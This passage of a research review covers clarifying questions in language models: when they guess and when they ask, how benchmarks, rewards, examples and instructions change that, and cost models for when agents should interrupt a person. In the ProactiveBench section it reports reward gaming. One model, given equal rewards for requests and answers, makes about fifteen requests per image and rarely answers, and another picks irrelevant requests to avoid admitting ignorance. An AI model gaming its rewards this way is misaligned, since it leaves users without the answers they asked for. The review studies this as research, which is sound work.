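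GPT-5 mini declined 63.2% of the questions on the ordinary test, but only 1.5% when told in the prompt that errors carried no penalty. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. So a single instruction about the stakes can greatly change how cautious a model is, without any change in its training.

Users rarely say how much an error would harm them, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Stated penalties would therefore help users mainly by changing what developers aim for. The experiment also measured only abstention, so a version for clarifying questions would need a simulated user who replies and a stated penalty for each question.

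Even if such tests led to models that ask more, the old tests might not be the original cause of the guessing. Developers can use any method to improve a score, including new example replies, so better scoring could also fix a habit that models learned from text.

### Ratings based on the next reply

Zhang and colleagues tested their proposal to rate a clarifying question by what happens after the user replies. They used short factual questions for which people had given several correct answers, and created a simulated user for each answer. The model wrote six clarifying questions, every simulated user replied to each one, and another model then answered the original request. Each clarifying question's score rose with the number of users who got the answer they expected. Preference training then made the model more likely to ask the higher-scoring questions.

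The table compares this method with the alternatives on 1,960 questions from AmbigQA. The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the users' expected answers that it gave.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
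| Always asks, then trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on two-turn ratings | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses when to ask, trained on two-turn ratings | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Two-turn ratings beat single-reply ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The extra turn may not account for all of the difference, because the single-reply ratings came from a general-purpose reward model, while the two-turn ratings came from the same kind of factual question as the test.

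Some of the benefit of asking may also have come from hints in the simulated user's replies. The simulated user knew the expected answer, and although the researchers discarded replies that stated it, the remaining replies could still narrow down the possibilities. On questions with only one correct answer, where there was no ambiguity to resolve, the Llama 2 system scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it always asked.

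The always-asking systems also avoid the hardest decision, whether to ask at all. When the models could choose, those trained only on examples asked in 12 to 43% of cases, and two-turn ratings raised this to 56 to 61%. But the training improved the models' questions more than their decisions about when to ask. The Llama 2 version's decisions were only slightly better than random. It scored 24.3, while a version that asked equally often but at random scored 23.4. Its decisions agreed with people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

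The method would address two of the possible reasons for low ratings. It shows what a question achieves, and its simulated users judge only the final answer, so they can't mark an assistant down for asking. Human raters could still dislike the question after seeing the whole conversation, so developers who use them may also need instructions that favor useful questions, like those for Arena-Hard's AI judge. But instructions alone would leave a rater guessing what the user would have said next.

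The training began with 8,000 examples, each pairing a request with a clarifying question that GPT-4 had written. The models learned to ask by imitating these examples before training on the ratings refined their questions, so better incentives alone can't explain the result.

### Rewarding the question or the result

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that accept images as well as text. The models had to identify things they couldn't see properly, such as an object behind some blocks, a subject in a blurred photo or a sketch with only its first line drawn. They could choose one of four answers, say they didn't know, or request help, for example by asking the user to move the blocks. If the request was suitable, the model received a new image.

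The models were right 79.8% of the time on average when given a clear image, but only 17.5% of the time when they had to ask for one. On the hidden objects, the figures were 98.3% and 8.2%. The models could recognise most of the objects but rarely made the requests that would have revealed them.

Some of the models that asked most often didn't seem to understand what their requests were for. When researchers replaced the useful requests in the answer options with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch, one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose requests 49% of the time, up from 37%. It seems to have chosen them to avoid answering "I don't know" rather than to get missing information. A remedy that only counts questions could count this as success.

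The researchers then used reinforcement learning on two of the models. A correct answer earned 1 point, a suitable request earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and anything else earned 0. The training covered only sketches and cropped photos, and each example ended after one reply. Under this scoring, answering earns, on average, the probability that the model's best answer is right, while a suitable request earns its full reward for certain. If a request earns 0.5, the model should ask when it is less than 50% sure, and if it earns 1, answering is never better than asking.

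Qwen2.5-VL-3B's results largely match this calculation. Before training, the model got 11.0% right and made 0.4 requests per image. A reward of 0.5 raised these figures to 37.4% and 0.9, and a reward of 0.75 raised them to 38.6% and 1.2. When the reward for a request equaled the reward for a correct answer, the model made 15.1 requests per image and rarely answered correctly. On one set of videos, its accuracy fell to 5.4%, compared with 55.6% for the version trained with a 0.75 reward.

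The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, didn't collapse this way. With equal rewards, it made 3.7 requests per image and got 40.7% right, up from 4.5% before training. When a model is certain, equal rewards make asking and answering equally good, so the outcome may depend on habits the model already had.

Both models also improved on kinds of image that they hadn't trained on, so they learned something more general than how to handle sketches and cropped photos. But the menu listed the possible requests for them. When the open models had to write their own replies, even the best one made a useful request in only 10.7% of its replies. The results also don't show why the models rarely asked before training. Earlier rewards could be responsible, but so could photo captions, which describe what is visible and don't include requests to move the camera.

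*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* rewards a model for the results of its questions rather than for asking them. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photos, deleted between one and fifteen details from each and rewrote the rest as a short request. Qwen3-8B could then question a simulated user before writing a full description. Its reward was the share of the deleted details it recovered, so a useless question added nothing to the reward.

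When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without any questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training was less successful at teaching the model when to stop asking. When the trained models decided for themselves how many questions to ask, the share they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower on average.

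The researchers also tested the model with 76 people. Each person saw a photo, wrote a request for a similar image and answered as many questions as they liked, up to fifteen. They answered 2.81 questions per round with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one. The trained model's final images were also slightly closer to the photo. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the conversation improved similarity by 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one.

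The trained model asked fewer questions, but the average conversation grew from 195 words to 267 because its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer. The rounds were still faster, at 440 seconds instead of 534. The models asked a question at every turn until the person stopped, so the test with people doesn't show whether the trained model would stop asking when it should.

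### Teaching by example

Good examples of clarifying questions are hard to collect because a question's value depends on what the other person knows. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, had a model generate its own examples. They deleted one fact from trivia questions that require several. Llama 3 8B then asked for the missing fact, and another model replied with the most relevant fact from a list of about forty. If the reply wasn't the deleted fact, Llama tried again, up to 40 times. They then fine-tuned Llama on the questions that had worked to create a model called Alexpaca.

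To measure how much a question helped, they had a third model answer the trivia question with and without the reply:

recovery = 100 × (score with the reply − score without it) / (score with all the facts − score without the reply)

On 7,404 questions, recovery rose from 26.9% for the original Llama to 37.2% for Alexpaca. That is a relative gain of 38%, although the abstract reports 27.6%. Repeating the trivia question instead of asking a new one achieved 22.5%, only 4.4 points below the original Llama. On a smaller set of 400 questions, one of the researchers scored 84.4%, GPT-4o 46.2% and Alexpaca 39.1%.

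The mistakes show that a model must not only be willing to ask but also ask for the information it lacks. In one case, GPT-4o knew that a man had served in the Nixon administration and needed to know when Nixon was in office. It asked which president the man had served under, while the human asked when Nixon was president.

Every model in this test had instructions to ask, so the results don't show whether such examples would make a model ask without being told. Alexpaca also learned by imitating examples that were selected by their results, which works much like a reward. Its success therefore isn't evidence that imitation caused models to guess in the first place.

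Models can also learn the wrong thing from examples in a prompt. De Min and colleagues showed models one or three conversations in which a request had led to the right answer. On the hidden objects, the models made about 1.5 more requests per image, but accuracy went from about 8% without examples to 6.7% with one and 12.0% with three. After one example, models often repeated its answer or kept making requests until they ran out of turns, copying the form of the conversation without learning when a request was useful.

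Changing the pretraining text would address the imitation explanation more directly, but the new text would have to resemble the situations in which models guess. Suppose quiz-like text contains 9,000 unclear questions and only nine lead to a clarifying question. Adding 1,000 cases in which somebody asks for clarification would raise the share from 0.1% to about 10%. Adding those cases to interviews with doctors instead would leave the share in quiz-like text unchanged, and a model might still guess whenever a request looked like a quiz.

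Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding examples of "I don't know" to the pretraining text would prevent most hallucinations, but their argument doesn't cover unclear requests.

If models guess because they have copied people's fear of embarrassment, developers could train them on stories about experts who ask questions comfortably. *Story Imprinting* found that 4,000 stories could give a model an unspoken dislike of spreadsheet tasks, so stories might also change how a model treats questions. But a model could learn to ask just from the many questions in these stories, so an increase in asking wouldn't by itself support the idea that models guess to avoid embarrassment.

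### Telling a model to ask

The easiest remedy is an instruction. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and follow-up questions to keep the conversation going. They then repeated their test on emotional support chats. Agreement with people is again on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the instruction | People |
|---|---|---|---|
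| Messages with a follow-up question (%) | 10.76 | 42.32 | 27.87 |
| Agreement on follow-ups | 12.47 | 26.41 | 36.41 |
| Messages with a clarifying question (%) | 0.00 | 1.16 | 3.05 |
| Agreement on clarifying | 0.00 | −1.65 | 48.45 |

The instruction made GPT-3.5 ask follow-up questions about 50% more often than people did. The researchers describe the improvement in timing as minimal, though agreement on follow-ups roughly doubled. The instruction failed more clearly on clarifying questions, which remained rare and matched people's timing slightly less well than chance. The model asked at most about 13 of them, so that result is weak evidence of how it would behave if it asked more.

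Newer models also respond to instructions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was waiting or busy. An instruction can show that a model is able to ask, but not why it usually doesn't, because the model could follow the instruction whether its reluctance came from training rewards or from the text it learned from.

Adding a hint about a specific problem has a similar weakness. When De Min and colleagues told models that moving an object might reveal what was behind it, or gave similar hints for other images, the models made an average of 1.9 more requests per image. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 25.8%, but in 16% of cases models kept making requests until they reached the limit and never answered.

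Developers also write general guidance for their models. *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to ask about genuine ambiguity but warns against asking more questions than a simple task needs. Kalai and colleagues point out that the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't say by how much.

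The ranking leaves out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer, which determines when a model should guess. If a correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, the ranking holds whether a wrong answer scores −0.1 or −9. A model should guess when it is more than 9% sure in the first case, but only when it is more than 90% sure in the second. "Genuine ambiguity" is similarly imprecise, since it could describe a request with a 5% chance of a wrong guess or one with a 50% chance. The examples and rewards used in training have to set the threshold, so if they favor guessing, written guidance can't correct the habit.

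### When is a question worth the user's attention?

Every kind of remedy can produce too many questions. Li and colleagues' reward made a model ask for clarification on 26.0% of questions that were already clear, GPT-3.5 asked more questions than people did after a simple instruction, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B almost stopped answering. A good remedy therefore has to account for the drawbacks of asking as well as the benefits.

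*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* defines the gain as follows:

value of a question = expected value of the best result after the reply − expected value of the best result without it

Suppose a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast for a furniture catalog, and the model has a 50% chance of guessing each of two details correctly, the table and the food. A picture with the right table is worth 10 and one with the wrong table is worth 2, so a guess is worth 6 on average. Asking about the table raises this to 10, a gain of 4. Suppose the wrong food would reduce the value by only 1, so asking about the food gains 0.5 on average. If the inconvenience of answering each question takes 1 off the value to the user, the model should ask about the table and guess the food, although it is equally unsure about both.

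The cost of a question also depends on whether anyone is available to answer it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that share one person's attention. A question costs the person an interruption and the time to reply, and the task may stand still in the meantime. If the person is available in any given period with probability a, the average wait is 1/a periods. The agents in this model can search for the missing information or ask, but they can't guess. If we add guessing as an option, an agent should ask rather than guess when

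e × R > i + h + w/a

where e is the chance that the guess is wrong, R is the cost of a wrong guess, i is the cost of the interruption, h is the cost of replying and w is the cost of each period of delay.

Suppose a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes, the interruption takes two minutes and the reply takes one. Each period of delay counts as three lost minutes. The table shows how likely the guess must be to fail before asking is worthwhile.

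| Situation | Cost of asking (minutes) | Ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| Person available half the time | 2 + 1 + 6 = 9 | 15% |
| Person available a tenth of the time | 2 + 1 + 30 = 33 | 55% |
| Agent has other useful work until the reply arrives | 2 + 1 = 3 | 5% |
| Person available half the time, and another agent is waiting for them | 2 + 1 + 6 + 6 = 15 | 25% |

The last row includes the delay to the other agent. In the researchers' model, when two agents can do nothing without the person, sharing that person adds a penalty of w/a, using the smaller w if the two tasks differ in urgency. A question worth asking when one agent works alone may therefore not be worth asking when several are waiting.

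The researchers compared rules for asking in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each. Agents that always asked instead of searching had an average cost 30.9% higher than the best possible policy. The difference was 6.3% when the person was always available and 60.1% when the person was available a quarter of the time. Agents that finished their other work, searched once and asked only if the search failed had a cost 43.1% higher than the best policy.

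When an agent has already asked and is waiting for the person, the researchers show that it should keep searching as long as

q × (h + w/a) > c

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds and c is the cost of that search. A successful search saves the person from replying and ends the wait. In one of their examples, h and w are 1, a is 0.5 and c is 0.1, so another search is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of success. Each failure makes success less likely, and in this example the agent should give up after five.

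An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can work while it waits for the reply. In another example, adding one step of useful work changed the best first move from searching to asking, and the chance that the person would have to answer rose from 50% to 75%. A developer who judged agents by how rarely they ask would prefer the worse policy in that case.
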